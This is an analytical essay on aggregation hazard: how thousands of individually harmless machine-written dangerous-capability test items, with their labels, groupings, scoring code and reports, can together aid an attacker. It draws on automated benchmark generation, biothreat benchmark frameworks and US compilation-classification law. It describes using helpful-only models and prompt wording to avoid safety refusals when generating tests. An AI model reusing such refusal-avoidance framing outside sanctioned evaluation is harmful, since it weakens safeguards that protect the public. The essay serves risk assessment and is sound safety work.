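# Aggregation hazard in large machine-generated collections of dangerous tasks

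## The question and the concepts it needs

AI developers and outside evaluators test new models for abilities that could help someone cause severe harm, and some now have other AI models write the tests. A team can end up with thousands of questions and exercises about dangerous activities, each of which looks harmless on its own. Aggregation hazard is the amount by which the danger of the whole set exceeds the sum of the dangers of its individual items.

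Suppose an evaluation team holds 4,000 machine-written tasks in one sensitive domain. A task (or probe) is one test item, made up of the instructions that a model receives and often a reference answer and a scoring rule. The team has sorted the tasks by topic and stores them with the labels, the scores of every model tested so far and a summary report. Together, these form the collection. A reviewer with the right expertise has read the tasks one by one and found nothing alarming. Another evaluation group now asks for a copy, and the team would also like to publish the set with its results. The team has to decide whether it can do either.

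There are ordinary scientific reasons to share. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that details of a developer's methods help outsiders interpret its results and find their limitations. There is also a reason to withhold that is unrelated to harm. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a research agenda from an international conference of AI scientists, recommends keeping evaluation materials secure so that developers find it harder to game them. That reason applies equally to harmless tests, so whoever decides should consider it separately from hazard.

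### What the tasks are for

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do things that would help someone cause severe harm. The agenda's second edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), lists cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear knowledge as things to test, along with psychological manipulation, deception, AI research and unconstrained autonomy. These tests measure a model's ability, which is separate from its inclination to use that ability. Developers use the results before release to argue that a model is safe enough to deploy, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI includes evaluations by outsiders.

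*FUSE* (2026), a framework for such evaluations, separates them from generic safety testing and notes that defining a dangerous capability requires a threat model, which is an account of who the attacker is, what they want and what they would have to do to get it. The threat model then shapes the tasks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the company's chemical and biological tests in these terms. The testers look beyond single questions and answers and ask whether a model can help an attacker through long processes that have many steps and bottlenecks and often fail.

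An evaluator who takes that seriously will write tasks for every step and put extra effort into the steps where attackers tend to get stuck. A test is more informative about real danger when it follows the real path closely and covers the hard parts in detail, but those features would also make the finished collection more interesting to someone who wanted to carry out the attack.

### Why a model writes them, and why it may be an unrestricted one

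Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) repeat the common complaints that human-made benchmarks take a lot of labour, that new models soon score near the top of them, and that they miss whatever their makers did not think to include. In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, they had one model invent tasks for another. It produced general tasks, such as puzzles and coding problems, for about ten cents each. At that price, the 4,000 tasks in the opening case would cost around $400, not counting the cost of having experts read them.

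Other developers of such tools report the same pressure. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that writes tests of a model's behaviour from a short description, and reports that four sets of tests took only a few days to conceive, refine and generate. Anthropic's announcement of the tool added that hand-made tests go out of date because they leak into later models' training data or because models outgrow them. *EvalBuilder* (2026) calls the reliance on manual design a growing bottleneck for model development and asks how much of the work language models can take over. It also notes that judging the quality of a generated benchmark often still takes substantial human expertise.

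Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, which complicates tests about dangerous activities because a refusal can look like a lack of knowledge. An unrestricted model, commonly called "helpful-only", is a version without that training that a developer uses for internal testing. Anthropic took several of its reported scores from such a version because refusals had lowered performance on the tests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* explains that the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on the worst a model could do. Testing without refusals is one way to make the estimate less optimistic.

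In those cases the unrestricted model is the one under test. Having it write the test is a further step, also motivated by refusals. An ordinary model may well turn down a request for thousands of tasks about how to do something terrible, because the request looks a lot like a harmful one. Refusals are a concern even in milder settings. Gupta and colleagues' tool measures behaviours such as sycophancy and sabotage, not knowledge of weapons, yet they give each stage of its generator an explanation of what the test is for, partly to "prevent safety refusals".

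Using an unrestricted model to write the tasks mostly avoids refusals (Anthropic found that even its helpful-only version occasionally refused). But an ordinary model might have refused to write some of the 4,000 tasks, and those refusals would have served as a crude first screening. Without them, whoever reads the output has to do all of the screening.

### Information hazard, uplift and the baseline

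In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Bostrom (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading, or possibly spreading, true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The definition covers potential spread, so an unpublished collection on a server can still be an information hazard, since someone may steal it or send it to the wrong address. It also covers information in general, including what a question reveals. Someone who reads a question about why a procedure tends to fail at its fourth stage learns that there is a fourth stage and that it tends to fail.

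Evaluators describe the size of an information hazard in terms of uplift, which is how much more a resource helps someone achieve a harmful goal than what they could already get. In an uplift study, researchers compare people who have an AI system with people who do not. Here the resource is the collection, and the baseline is whatever an attacker could find or produce without it.

Anthropic's expert testers rate a model's uplift on a scale from 0 to 4. A model scores 0 if it offers nothing useful beyond textbooks and a simple web search, 1 for a rudimentary synthesis of published work at the level of a junior specialist, 2 if it saves an expert meaningful time, and 4 for rare insights of the kind a world-leading expert might supply. The scale is for models, and nobody should assume that a collection of test questions would score anything on it. But the scale implies that a resource can provide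 uplift over the public record without containing new facts, by bringing known facts together or saving time.

The baseline, meaning what an attacker "could already get", also changes over time. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* estimates that models anyone can download trail the best closed ones by 3 to 12 months, depending on the ability. The baseline therefore now includes a capable model, and a collection that offered uplift over a library two years ago may offer less today to an attacker who also has a downloaded model.

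### Danger beyond the sum of the items

With these pieces the definition of aggregation hazard can be more exact. Let $h(t_i)$ be the expected harm from an attacker getting task $t_i$ alone, and $H(C)$ the expected harm from the attacker getting the whole collection $C$, both measured against the same baseline. Then the aggregation hazard is

$$A = H(C) - \sum_i h(t_i).$$

Some invented numbers show what the aggregation hazard $A$ does and does not capture. Suppose the reviewer raises an alarm at any task worth 1 unit of harm or more, and each of the 4,000 tasks is worth 0.01, for a sum of 40. If the whole collection is also worth 40, $A$ is zero, even though the small harms add up to forty times that of the mildest task that would alarm the reviewer. If the 4,000 tasks are really 100 tasks reworded forty times each, an attacker gains about as much from the whole collection as from the 100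 originals, so $H(C)$ is near 1 and $A$ is about −39. Putting the tasks together creates new danger only if the collection is worth more than 40. If it is worth 100, for example, $A$ is 60.

Whoever decides whether to share the collection ultimately cares about $H(C)$. $A$ needs separate treatment because reviewers can't detect it by reading items one at a time, however carefully, whereas they could in principle find the other 40 units by scoring every task and adding up the scores.

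Aggregation hazard is easy to confuse with two related problems. One is a task that is dangerous by itself, perhaps because its reference answer includes information that should not circulate. Item review is meant to catch such tasks so that they can be deleted or rewritten. The opening case assumes that the reviewer has done this properly.

The other problem concerns the answers a model gives during testing. A harmless question can produce a harmful answer, especially from an unrestricted model. Charnock and colleagues warn that detailed evaluation transcripts might reveal hazardous information, and they suggest redacting material that is not core to the results, limiting high-risk reports to evaluators with strong security, or using non-disclosure agreements. A team can store transcripts apart from tasks and decide separately how to handle each. If it keeps them in the same folder, it has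 to solve both problems, because solving the transcript problem does not solve the task problem.

### Two versions of the worry, and the reply

A stage magician's vanishing act can serve as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task, with "harm" meaning that a rival works out how the act is done. Someone writes forty test questions related to the act. They include what a half-silvered mirror shows when the light behind it is brighter than the light in front, how to make a trapdoor close silently, and how long eyes take to recover from a flash. Opticians, carpenters and physiologists will answer such questions for free, and no single question reveals how the act is done.

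One worry is that the set organizes scattered knowledge. Knowledge about the mirror, the hinge and the eye belongs to different trades, and the rival may never have considered them together. If the questions are sorted under headings such as "before the curtain", "the flash" and "the exit", the rival has something close to a running order and can see which parts depend on which.

The other version is that the set directs attention. If the forty questions are shuffled and their headings removed, the rival loses the running order but can still see that somebody thought mirrors, trapdoors and flashes worth asking about and left out wires and body doubles. Bostrom calls this an attention hazard and observes that there are countless ways to do harm, so an adversary faces "a vast search task" in finding the most promising one. A pointer to a few good candidates shortens the search even when every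 candidate is public. A set can direct attention without organizing, because organizing requires covering a good part of the route, while a dozen well-chosen items might be enough to direct attention.

A simple reply to both is that rearranging public facts reveals nothing that wasn't already public. Bostrom mentions this view only to call it a mistake, but it deserves fuller consideration. Textbooks, review articles and university courses have organized the same facts for decades, usually with explanations, and a test set is a poor substitute for any of them because it contains mostly questions and few explanations. On this view, anyone skilled enough to act on the material could also find and organize it. An attacker who lacks that skill can ask a downloaded model for an outline, which will be shorter and better organized than 4,000 test items.

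The reply can hold even if organization is valuable, as long as the attacker can get as much of it elsewhere and the collection therefore gives almost no uplift over the baseline. The uplift depends largely on what the attacker lacks. Someone who already knows what to look for and is missing one specific fact gains little from a set of questions about public knowledge. Someone who has access to every fact but doesn't know which ones matter might gain more, unless other sources already provide that guidance just as easily.

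On this view, caution also has a drawback, because a team that restricts access to a harmless collection leaves other evaluators with one less way to check its results. Bostrom himself offers another argument for openness when he warns that clumsy attempts to suppress a topic often backfire, because an adversary who notices that someone is hiding an idea may conclude that it is valuable. The same 4,000 tasks might attract less attention in a public repository, among thousands of other test sets, than behind a notice that access is restricted.

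## How a model writes thousands of tasks and what the collection holds

Judging the 4,000 tasks in the opening case requires knowing how a program produces that many and what it saves along the way. Automated Capability Discovery, a method by Lu and colleagues, is a well-documented example, with published code, instructions to the models and logs. Its tasks were general and did not test dangerous knowledge, but the procedure does not depend on the subject matter.

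### How the program builds its archive

In the program, a "scientist" model writes tasks and a "subject" model attempts them. A single model can fill both roles, as GPT-4o did in the main run. Finished tasks go into an archive, which the researchers seed with trivial examples such as repeating a greeting word for word. In each round, the program shows the scientist one earlier task in full and short summaries of several others, then prompts it to write something new.

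The scientist answers with a task family, which is a short Python program in a format adapted from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. Each family contains two closely related tasks, along with the instructions the subject will read and a function that scores the reply. If there is only one right answer, the function checks for it. For an open-ended task such as writing a story, it passes the reply to a GPT-4o judge, sometimes with a list of criteria. The scientist also supplies a name, a description, the ability the family measures and an estimate of its difficulty for a person, from 1 to 5. Before all this, it writes brief reasoning, which can include why the ability is worth testing and whether it expects the subject to succeed.

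The scientist can then revise the draft up to five times. Each time, the program tries the draft on the subject and reports the result, and the scientist looks for coding errors, unclear instructions and ways to score well without doing the work. The scientist can also make the task harder or easier to suit the subject.

The program then filters the task families for novelty. It converts a summary of each new family into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and uses it to find the five closest families in the archive. GPT-4o then judges whether the new family is "interestingly new" compared with those five. If it is, the subject attempts it five times, and the program counts a success rate of at least 60% as a pass. The program stores both the task and the result in the archive.

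After the last round, the program plots all the embeddings in two dimensions, and a clustering algorithm marks the dense areas as groups. The scientist receives these groups along with the tasks, the scores and the subject's replies. The scientist then identifies surprising successes and failures, describes what the tasks in each group have in common, and combines these findings into a report on what the subject can and can't do.

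### What the runs produced

In the main run, 5,000 rounds yielded 1,330 families in 25 groups. About 20% of new proposals still passed the novelty filter at the end, so the program could still produce new tasks. Lu and colleagues then replaced GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 3.5 as the scientist and kept GPT-4o as the subject. This run yielded 2,873 families in 46 groups, and many of the tasks crossed disciplines. Sonnet's proposals passed the filter more than twice as often (57% against 27%), but GPT-4o ran the filter both times and may have been more likely to rate another model's proposals as novel than its own.

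The ten cents per task mentioned earlier is the price of a proposal. The main run cost $450, or about 34 cents for each family that survived. At that rate, 4,000 surviving families would cost about $1,350 rather than $400, which is still very little. Three shorter runs from different random starting points covered much the same range of tasks, so an outsider with the same models could probably make a similar set. This matters when deciding whether to keep the collection secret.

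People recruited online checked the tasks from the main run and judged 92.2% of them clear and valid. Their verdicts on GPT-4o's answers mostly matched the automatic scores, with an F1 of 0.86. (F1 combines the share of automatic passes that people also passed with the share of people's passes that the automatic scoring also passed, and 1 means perfect agreement.) The automatic scoring tended to be lenient, and it matched people's verdicts less often on tasks they rated very difficult. A dangerous collection would be harder to check this way, because people recruited online usually can't tell whether an answer to a specialized question is right.

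The paper's safety section is mostly about running the program safely. The researchers executed the generated code in isolated containers, told the scientist not to use the internet or the file system, and searched the code for attempts to do so. They also argue that finding unexpected abilities early lets developers fix problems before release. They do not discuss whether the archive itself could be hazardous. That omission is reasonable for a set of puzzles and stories, but it leaves a team using the method in a sensitive domain without guidance on that risk.

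In such a domain, the novelty filter would probably raise coverage, the share of the steps toward a goal that a collection mentions at least once. The filter rejects near-repeats, which pushes the scientist towards parts of the subject that the archive lacks. The automatic grouping is less dangerous than it may seem, because it groups similar tasks and the steps toward a goal are often quite different from each other. If it were run on the questions about the magician's vanishing act, it would put the questions about mirrors in one group and those about hinges in another, but it wouldn't show that the flash comes before the exit.

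### Why some evaluators want the links

Evaluators who want their tests to follow an attacker's path have to organize the tests that way themselves. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I* (Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues, 2025) does this with a hierarchy of five levels: categories, elements, tasks, queries and prompts. Categories are broad areas of activity, and elements are their parts. A "task" here is something an attacker would do, not a test item. Queries are questions an attacker might ask in order to do it. Prompts are the test items, the exact wordings given to a model. An evaluator can trace every prompt back through the levels to its category.

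The team's main complaint about earlier test sets is that a long list of separate questions can hide what a model can help with. They imagine a model that fails 75% of the questions about hands-on know-how, but whose correct answers to the other 25% add up to fairly complete instructions for one of the attacker's tasks. The low score would then understate the danger. Suppose the forty questions about the magician's act divide evenly among the mirror, the trapdoor, the flash and the exit. A model that answers any ten correctly scores 25%. If all ten concern the trapdoor, a rival can build it, but if they are spread over the four parts, the rival may not be able to build anything.

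Links also help evaluators avoid counting the same improvement many times. If a single skill decides the answers to 10 or 20 questions, a small improvement in that skill looks like a large jump in the total score. When the questions are grouped by the attacker's task they serve, an evaluator can see that the improvement is limited to one task.

Building the hierarchy took a lot of human work. Ten biosecurity experts reviewed a draft of the top two levels, then supplied 117 attacker tasks under 9 categories and 27 elements. They marked each task as essential or merely helpful, noted the circumstances in which it applied, and estimated how much AI might contribute. Seven experts and eight people with little or no technical background then wrote 2,991 queries. The team included the second group because less skilled attackers would ask different questions. It cut the queries to 1,361 by removing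 those that were unclear, repetitive, not specific to the subject, or easy for anyone to answer without AI.

Ackerman and colleagues recognized that the structure is a hazard as well as a strength. They thought the ordered list of 117 tasks might give an attacker a step-by-step "blueprint", so they restricted it to vetted users. They published the categories and elements, which they considered too general to add anything substantive to the existing literature, but after a review they withheld the details of four of the nine categories from the public version. These were expert judgements, not measurements, and the team says that the extent of the danger is unknown and that releasing the full structure would need a formal assessment. They also found that the process the list describes often branches and loops back, which suggests that the list is less of a recipe than the word "blueprint"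 implies.

### From the hierarchy to a finished dataset

Ackerman, Kallenborn and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models II*, collected more than 7,000 candidate prompts from web-based prompt writing, red teaming (in which people play the attacker) and existing test sets. They cut these to 1,010 by removing duplicates, checking quality and keeping only prompts that could reveal uplift, meaning prompts that someone using ordinary search tools could not easily answer.

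The selection makes the test more informative, because a model that can answer these prompts offers something a search engine does not. It also makes the set unlike a random sample of questions about the subject. The team recorded why it included each prompt, for example because the information might not be online or would take hours to find. A copy of the dataset that includes those reasons is therefore also a rough survey of what is missing from public sources or hard to find there.

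Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III*, tested a model on the set. The set comes in three formats: one with all the specifics filled in, one with placeholders for particular organisms, and one with placeholders for both organisms and locations. None includes reference answers, which the team cites as one reason the information hazard is low. Without reference answers, no program can score the replies automatically, so the team needed 15 experts, who each rated roughly 200 to 400 replies for accuracy, completeness, novelty, safety and how likely a user would be to accept them.

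Leaving out the reference answers achieves less than it seems to, because a model's highly rated replies can serve much the same purpose. After the pilot, the team had 942 of the model's replies, which experts had rated for accuracy and completeness. The team could also identify 124 prompts whose replies exceeded the more cautious of its two risk thresholds. It published the ratings only in summary form and did not list the 124 prompts. It also withheld the name of the model, which had refused only about 8% of the prompts, because publicizing the model's performance could itself be an information hazard. The paper describes the three formats and mentions a guide for users, but it does not say who may obtain the dataset.

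*BioVeil MATRIX* (2026), a study of weaknesses in AI systems that do biological research, calls the framework an important step but faults it for lacking a model of how misuse unfolds from beginning to end and a scale for how it escalates. Evaluators have good reason to want both, but adding them would link the tasks in the collection more closely.

### When each item is an answer

Prompts and tasks are mostly questions, and the problem is different when a program generates answers. *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment with a model that a company used to design medicines. The researchers set the model to seek out toxicity, which it normally avoided, and in less than six hours it listed about 40,000 candidate molecules that met their threshold. Some were already known to be dangerous and others were new.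 The researchers made none of them, so the list rests on the model's predictions.

A single entry on that list could be hazardous, and reading the entries one at a time would be enough to reveal the danger. The combination matters much less, because an attacker who needs one good candidate gains little from the 40,000th. The whole list is therefore probably worth less to the attacker than the sum of its entries, which would make the aggregation hazard $A$ negative even though the list is very dangerous. In the opening case, by contrast, each item is harmless but the combination may not be. Urbina and colleagues also pointed out that they could erase the molecules but not the knowledge of how to generate them again, and the same applies to test tasks written by a program.

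### Dangerous-domain collections in 2026

The opening case combines automation like Lu and colleagues' with a subject like Ackerman and colleagues'. Few public accounts describe that combination, though developers may well run such systems without disclosing them. In the published work, people still do much of the design. *DRYLAB-Bench* (2026), a set of hazardous biological design tasks, derived eight risk categories from regulations and policy documents. Two computational biology experts then led the initial design of the scenarios, and language models only assisted.

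The *FUSE* evaluation framework automates the testing and scoring more than the writing of tasks. Each dangerous domain has its own module, with multiple-choice questions, scenarios for longer conversations, open-ended queries and a scoring rubric. The chemical and biological module has 3,773 questions, 298 scenarios and 200 queries. The questions and queries came from existing test sets, which brought in some repetition. Of the 200 queries, 38 were close copies of others in wording, leaving 162 distinct ones.

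A language model scores the conversations and the open-ended answers, and the developers compared its scores with those of three experts on 50 items of each kind. The model ranked the items in broadly the same order as the experts, with rank correlations of 0.78 for conversations and 0.63 for answers. But on a 100-point scale, it scored conversations an average of 23.8 points higher than the experts did, which made them look safer, and answers 18.4 points higher, which made them look more harmful. The developers therefore use the automatic scores to compare models, not to measure absolute risk. A team with 4,000 machine-written tasks is likely to see similar errors if it relies on a model to judge how harmful the answers are.

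The module also shows how much the labels in a collection can contain. The multiple-choice questions carry difficulty values that come from the results of twelve commercial models. If $p_i$ is the share of those models that answered question $i$ correctly, its difficulty is

$$b_i = \log\frac{1-p_i}{p_i-0.25},$$

where 0.25 is the success rate of pure guessing among four options. A question that nine of the twelve models get right has a difficulty of about −0.7, and one that only four get right has a difficulty of about 2.1. In a dangerous domain, a high value marks a question that commercial models tend to get wrong, so an attacker would do better to look for the answer somewhere else.

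The developers also sorted the questions into eighteen classes of ability, using a model and some manual checks. Only 304 of the 3,773 questions concern specific hazards, and nearly all the rest are ordinary background science. Anyone with the labels can filter for those 304 in seconds, while finding them without the labels would take expertise and patience. The 304 questions rank the twelve models in nearly the same order as the full bank (a correlation of 0.93), so most of the bank adds little to that comparison.

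The *FUSE* developers keep the questions, scenarios, full instructions, replies and logs under controlled access, but their paper gives a table of item counts by class. In *BioDisclose* (2026), a biomedical test set, the developers make a similar separation within each record. Each record has a four-part identifier for its domain, scenario, way of asking and wording variant. The developers keep this identifier when they sanitize a record, so that other researchers can check the set's composition and reproduce the statistics. Anyone who receives the sanitized records can still see which ones belong together.

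### An inventory for the reviewer

A request for "the tasks" can therefore cover different things. The reviewer in the opening case read 4,000 questions, while a program like Lu and colleagues' would leave behind several other kinds of material.

| Part | What it contains | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | The instructions that the tested model reads, with any background | Facts or steps that the wording gives away |
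| Reference answers | Correct answers, or the criteria for a good one | Whether the team also stores highly rated model replies |
| Scoring code | Programs and rubrics that mark the replies | Answers written into the code |
| Difficulty and success labels | Estimated or measured difficulty, and each model's results | Whether filtering by label isolates a hazardous subset |
| Groupings | Topic clusters, hierarchies, identifiers and embeddings | Whether the groups follow topics or the steps of an attack |
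| Summary report | An account of each group, with selected examples | Conclusions that no single task contains |
| Discarded proposals | Rejected drafts and the reasoning behind them | Whether anyone has read them |

Scoring code is easy to overlook because it looks routine. Lu and colleagues told the scientist never to put the answer in the instructions, but the scoring function for any task with a single right answer needs some way to recognize it. Often the simplest way is to write the answer into the code, so a team that deletes a column of reference answers but shares the code may still be sharing the answers.

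Deleting the groupings has a similar weakness. The program computed them from names, descriptions and sample instructions, so anyone who has those can run a clustering algorithm and approximately recover them. An ordered hierarchy that took ten experts to build would be harder to reconstruct, though a capable model might rebuild part of it.

A team adds success labels to its collection each time it reuses it. Lu and colleagues ran the 1,330 families from the main run on a second, weaker model, Llama3-8B, with the same instructions and scoring. The results showed, group by group, where one model beat the other. In a dangerous domain, someone could use such results to choose which model to ask about each kind of task.

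The summary report is short enough for a reviewer to read in full, and it is also the part people are most likely to forward. It may contain more human judgement than readers would expect in an automatically generated report. Lu and colleagues wanted to single out surprising results, but their online recruits called about 37% of the tasks surprising, and the model's choices often differed from the researchers', so the researchers picked the examples by hand. In a dangerous domain, an expert would pick them, and readers could see from the selection which results an expert finds important.

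The discarded proposals may well outnumber everything else. At the survival rate of the main run, a team that kept 4,000 families would have discarded about 11,000 proposals. If it rejected them only for being faulty or too similar to others, they would contain little that is new. But a team working in a sensitive domain would probably also reject the most dangerous proposals, and unless it deletes them, they will remain in the logs with the 4,000 that the reviewer approved.

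## Whether harmless items can make a harmful collection

Long before anyone tested AI models for dangerous abilities, US officials argued over whether a document made up entirely of unclassified facts could be classified. Classifying a document restricts who may see it because its release could damage national security. Officials call such a document a compilation, an orderly arrangement of existing items from many sources. Agencies have classified compilations like this, people who wanted to read them have sued, and a specialist inside the system has argued that the practice is mostly a mistake. The disputed documents resemble the 4,000 tasks in the opening case because each item looked harmless alone but the collection as a whole raised concern.

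### The rule for compilations

Section 1.7(e) of President Barack Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) allows officials to classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if the compiled information reveals "an additional association or relationship" that the items do not reveal separately. The association must also meet the order's usual standards for classification, which require an official to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could cause. If there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy, officials must leave the information unclassified.

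Someone therefore has to name the association between the items and explain the harm, because a large number of items on a sensitive subject is not enough. If a reviewer applied the same rule to the 4,000 tasks, it might be enough to point out that the questions together show which of two procedures has to come first, but not that there are a lot of questions about a terrible subject.

The rule is older than Obama's order, and the growth of computer networks made it more tempting to use. In July 2008, the Navy cited the large volume of data on its networks and websites when it told its classifiers to consider compilation as they updated their guides. The Federation of American Scientists, reporting on the instructions, called the practice contested and easy to abuse because it depends on subjective judgement even more than other classification decisions do.

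### Quist's case against it

Arvin Quist, a classification officer at a nuclear site in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, argued in *Classification of Compilations of Information* (1991) that a compilation of unclassified items should itself be unclassified if the compiler has added nothing of substance.

The argument starts from what the Department of Energy's classifiers called the keystone principle, which says that nobody may divide classified information into parts that are all unclassified. Quist compares a secret photograph to a jigsaw puzzle. If anyone may have all the pieces, anyone can reassemble the photograph, so at least one key piece has to be secret. So if the classifiers have applied the principle correctly and every piece is unclassified, putting the pieces together cannot reveal a secret. When a compilation does seem to reveal one, somebody has probably left an item unclassified by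 mistake, and the remedy is to classify it.

Quist also reasons that if releasing one item at the lowest level of secrecy does 1 unit of damage, releasing an unclassified item does 0 by definition, so the damage from releasing any number of unclassified items still adds up to 0.

The most practical argument is that an adversary can compile the items without help. Restricting the government's copy achieves little if the items are available elsewhere. It also costs money and damages the credibility of the whole system, because people who see a secrecy stamp on information nobody can protect may take other stamps less seriously. Complaints about excessive secrecy continue. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (2026), Lauren Harper calls overclassification rampant and says it deprives the public and lawmakers of vital insight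 into what the government does.

If Quist is right, the 4,000 tasks are harmful as a set only if particular tasks reveal something harmful, so a reviewer who worries about the set should look for those tasks and remove them.

However, Quist's rule requires a classifier to assume that the reader is highly qualified in the field and already knows all the related unclassified information. The reviewer in the opening case had the right expertise but read the tasks one by one. To meet Quist's standard, the reviewer would have to ask what a specialist could infer from each task combined with the public literature and the other 3,999 tasks.

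There is also an important exception for compilations that contain something the individual items did not. Officials may classify these if the addition is sensitive by itself or in combination with the rest. Such additions need an expert, who might select the reliable values for a technical handbook or comment on the accuracy of published findings in a review article. Quist's examples of compilations without added substance include a table of road distances between cities and an alphabetical directory of a town's residents. These are useful, but a clerk could make them.

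Quist supports the distinction with copyright law, which protects a compiler's selection of facts but leaves the facts free for anyone to use. For example, the names of the companies in the Dow Jones stock index are public, but choosing which companies to include takes judgement. Quist also quotes guidance from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which lists two additions that might justify secrecy: that a compilation is complete for its purpose, and that it represents an official evaluation. A developer adds both when it describes its tasks as a complete, expert-approved test of a dangerous ability.

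### What the courts accepted

American judges have heard several cases about compilations, mostly after people requested the documents under the Freedom of Information Act. Quist's best example of a ruling for disclosure is *Florence v. Department of Defense* (1976). The department had begun to classify indexes of research reports whose titles were all unclassified, because it thought the titles together revealed the direction of military research. A court ordered it to release every unclassified entry, which in practice meant the whole document. The court never ruled on whether the department was entitled to classify the compilation.

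In *Halperin v. National Security Council* (1978), the D.C. District Court allowed the government to withhold two lists of titles, many of them unclassified, of memoranda on foreign policy and defence. Morton Halperin, a former council official, had requested the lists. The government conceded that releasing a small number of certain titles would do no harm, but argued that the full lists, in order, would show when the President's advisers had turned to each problem and which documents a foreign spy should try to get. Halperin replied that the lists would mislead a foreign power, because presidents make many decisions outside the memorandum system. The judge left open a later request for the unclassified titles in "scrambled" order. Quist accepts the result because the compiler had added the dates and the sequence.

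The D.C. Circuit's *Taylor v. Department of the Army* (1982) is harder to fit into Quist's scheme. A newspaper reporter had requested four readiness ratings for each of 168 Army units. Under the Army's own regulation, a single unit's ratings were unclassified, but the regulation contained a formula for combining the ratings of small units into those of larger ones. With all 672 ratings and the formula, a reader could work out the relative strength of the Army's major units. Nobody had selected the ratings with any special skill or written comments on them. The appeals court nevertheless found an "added factor" in the combination and reversed a lower court's order to release the ratings.

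Quist objects that the Army's strength was not new information, because it followed from the ratings. Quist argues that if it needed protection, the Army should have classified the ratings themselves. The Army did this about two months after the reporter's request, when it changed the regulation to make each unit's ratings confidential. The government later won on the theory that Quist rejected.

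These victories are weak evidence about how much harm a compilation does. Judges give great weight to officials' sworn statements on national security, and the judge in Halperin's case decided without looking at the lists. The lower court in the Army case doubted that the ratings revealed much, partly because each one combined at least 25 factors into one number. Intelligent people found the danger plausible in these cases, but nobody measured it.

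The Third Circuit's *American Friends Service Committee v. Department of Defense* (1987) is the most useful opinion for someone reviewing a collection, because the judges tried to separate the ways a compilation could do harm. The case concerned bulletins listing military research reports, with about 12,334 entries in a single year. The judges observed that the order of the entries might reveal information, in which case the department could delete the dates. The number of entries might also make the overall picture "guessable", like a jigsaw puzzle with missing pieces, in which case the department could release fewer of them. Finally, a knowledgeable reader might draw conclusions from several reports on related topics, which would depend on how much each entry contained.

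The parties disagreed on that last point. One expert stated that very few entries included a summary of the report, while another gave figures that implied about 74% did. The judges accepted that a compilation could in principle be dangerous, but they sent the case back to find out what the entries contained and how many had already appeared in a public catalogue. A reviewer has to answer the same questions about a task collection. A fix for one problem may not fix another. Shuffling the 4,000 tasks removes their order, for example, but an expert can still draw conclusions from the detailed wording of related tasks.

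### Where the sum of zeros fails

Quist's arithmetic assumes that the harm of two items together is the sum of their separate harms. That assumption needs a further term. If $h(a)$ and $h(b)$ are the harms of releasing items $a$ and $b$ alone, the harm of releasing both is

$$H(\{a,b\}) = h(a) + h(b) + I(a,b),$$

where $I(a,b)$ is the interaction, the extra harm (or the saving) that comes from having both. If both items are harmless alone, the first two terms are zero, but the interaction can still be positive.

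A surprise party is a harmless example. Maya's birthday is on Saturday. One note on the family calendar says that her favourite restaurant will be closed that evening for a private event. Another says that her brother, who lives abroad, will land on Friday. Let the harm be the chance that Maya guesses there will be a party. Restaurants hold private events all the time and brothers visit, so suppose that either note alone leaves the chance at zero. Once she has read both, suppose it is 60%. Then

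$$H(\{a,b\}) = 0 + 0 + 0.6 = 0.6.$$

Quist would answer that the family made a mistake when it treated both notes as harmless. After one is on the calendar, the other is worth 0.6, and somebody should take it down. In symbols, the harm of $b$ to a reader who already has $a$ is

$$h(b \mid a) = h(b) + I(a,b),$$

and that is the number a classifier should look at when assuming a well-informed reader. The keystone principle survives the example, but the sum of zeros does not. Zeros add up to zero only if the reviewer scored each item as an addition to everything else that the reader has. A reviewer who scores each item alone leaves out all the interactions.

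Quist's remedy also works only if someone controls at least one of the items. If the restaurant has posted its closure online and the brother has told all his friends about his flight, the family can't withdraw either fact. It can only decide whether to write them next to each other. A team whose tasks come from textbooks is often in this position, because it can delete a task but the fact behind it remains public. The harm of putting public facts side by side depends on whether the reader would have connected them anyway. Maya probably would have if she had seen both, since she knows when her birthday is, but an attacker who has to pick two useful facts out of a library is less likely to make the connection.

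A collection of thousands of tasks has too many interactions to check. The 4,000 tasks form 7,998,000 pairs. At one minute per pair and 2,000 working hours a year, one reviewer would need about 67 years to check them all. There are also more than 10 billion groups of three, and a group of three can be revealing even if none of its pairs is.

The individual interactions could also be too small to notice. In the invented figures from the opening case, each task accounted for 0.01 units of harm and the whole collection for 100, including an aggregation hazard of 60. If that 60 came entirely from pairs, the average pair would contribute 0.0000075 units, about one thirteen-hundredth of what a single task contributes. A reviewer could examine any number of pairs and find none that seemed to matter. In practice the hazard would probably be concentrated in a few combinations, but a reviewer would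 need to know the attacker's route to know where to look.

Interactions can also be negative. Quist mentions a list of 100 secret codes that all open the same computer system. One code is enough to get in, so the other 99 add very little. If two codes each do 1 unit of damage when released alone, and still do only 1 unit in total when released together, the interaction is −1. Reworded versions of the same task overlap in the same way, so a program with a poor novelty filter may produce a set whose total harm is much less than the sum of its items' individual harms.

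Another problem with the arithmetic is that an unclassified item may not be entirely harmless. According to Quist's *Information-Disclosure Risks and Benefits* (1993), a chapter of a longer book, officials usually weigh the damage from releasing an item against the benefits of openness, although the executive order then in force did not require them to. Some items are therefore unclassified because someone judged a small risk worth taking. The sum of 4,000 small risks may be large even if none of them interact.

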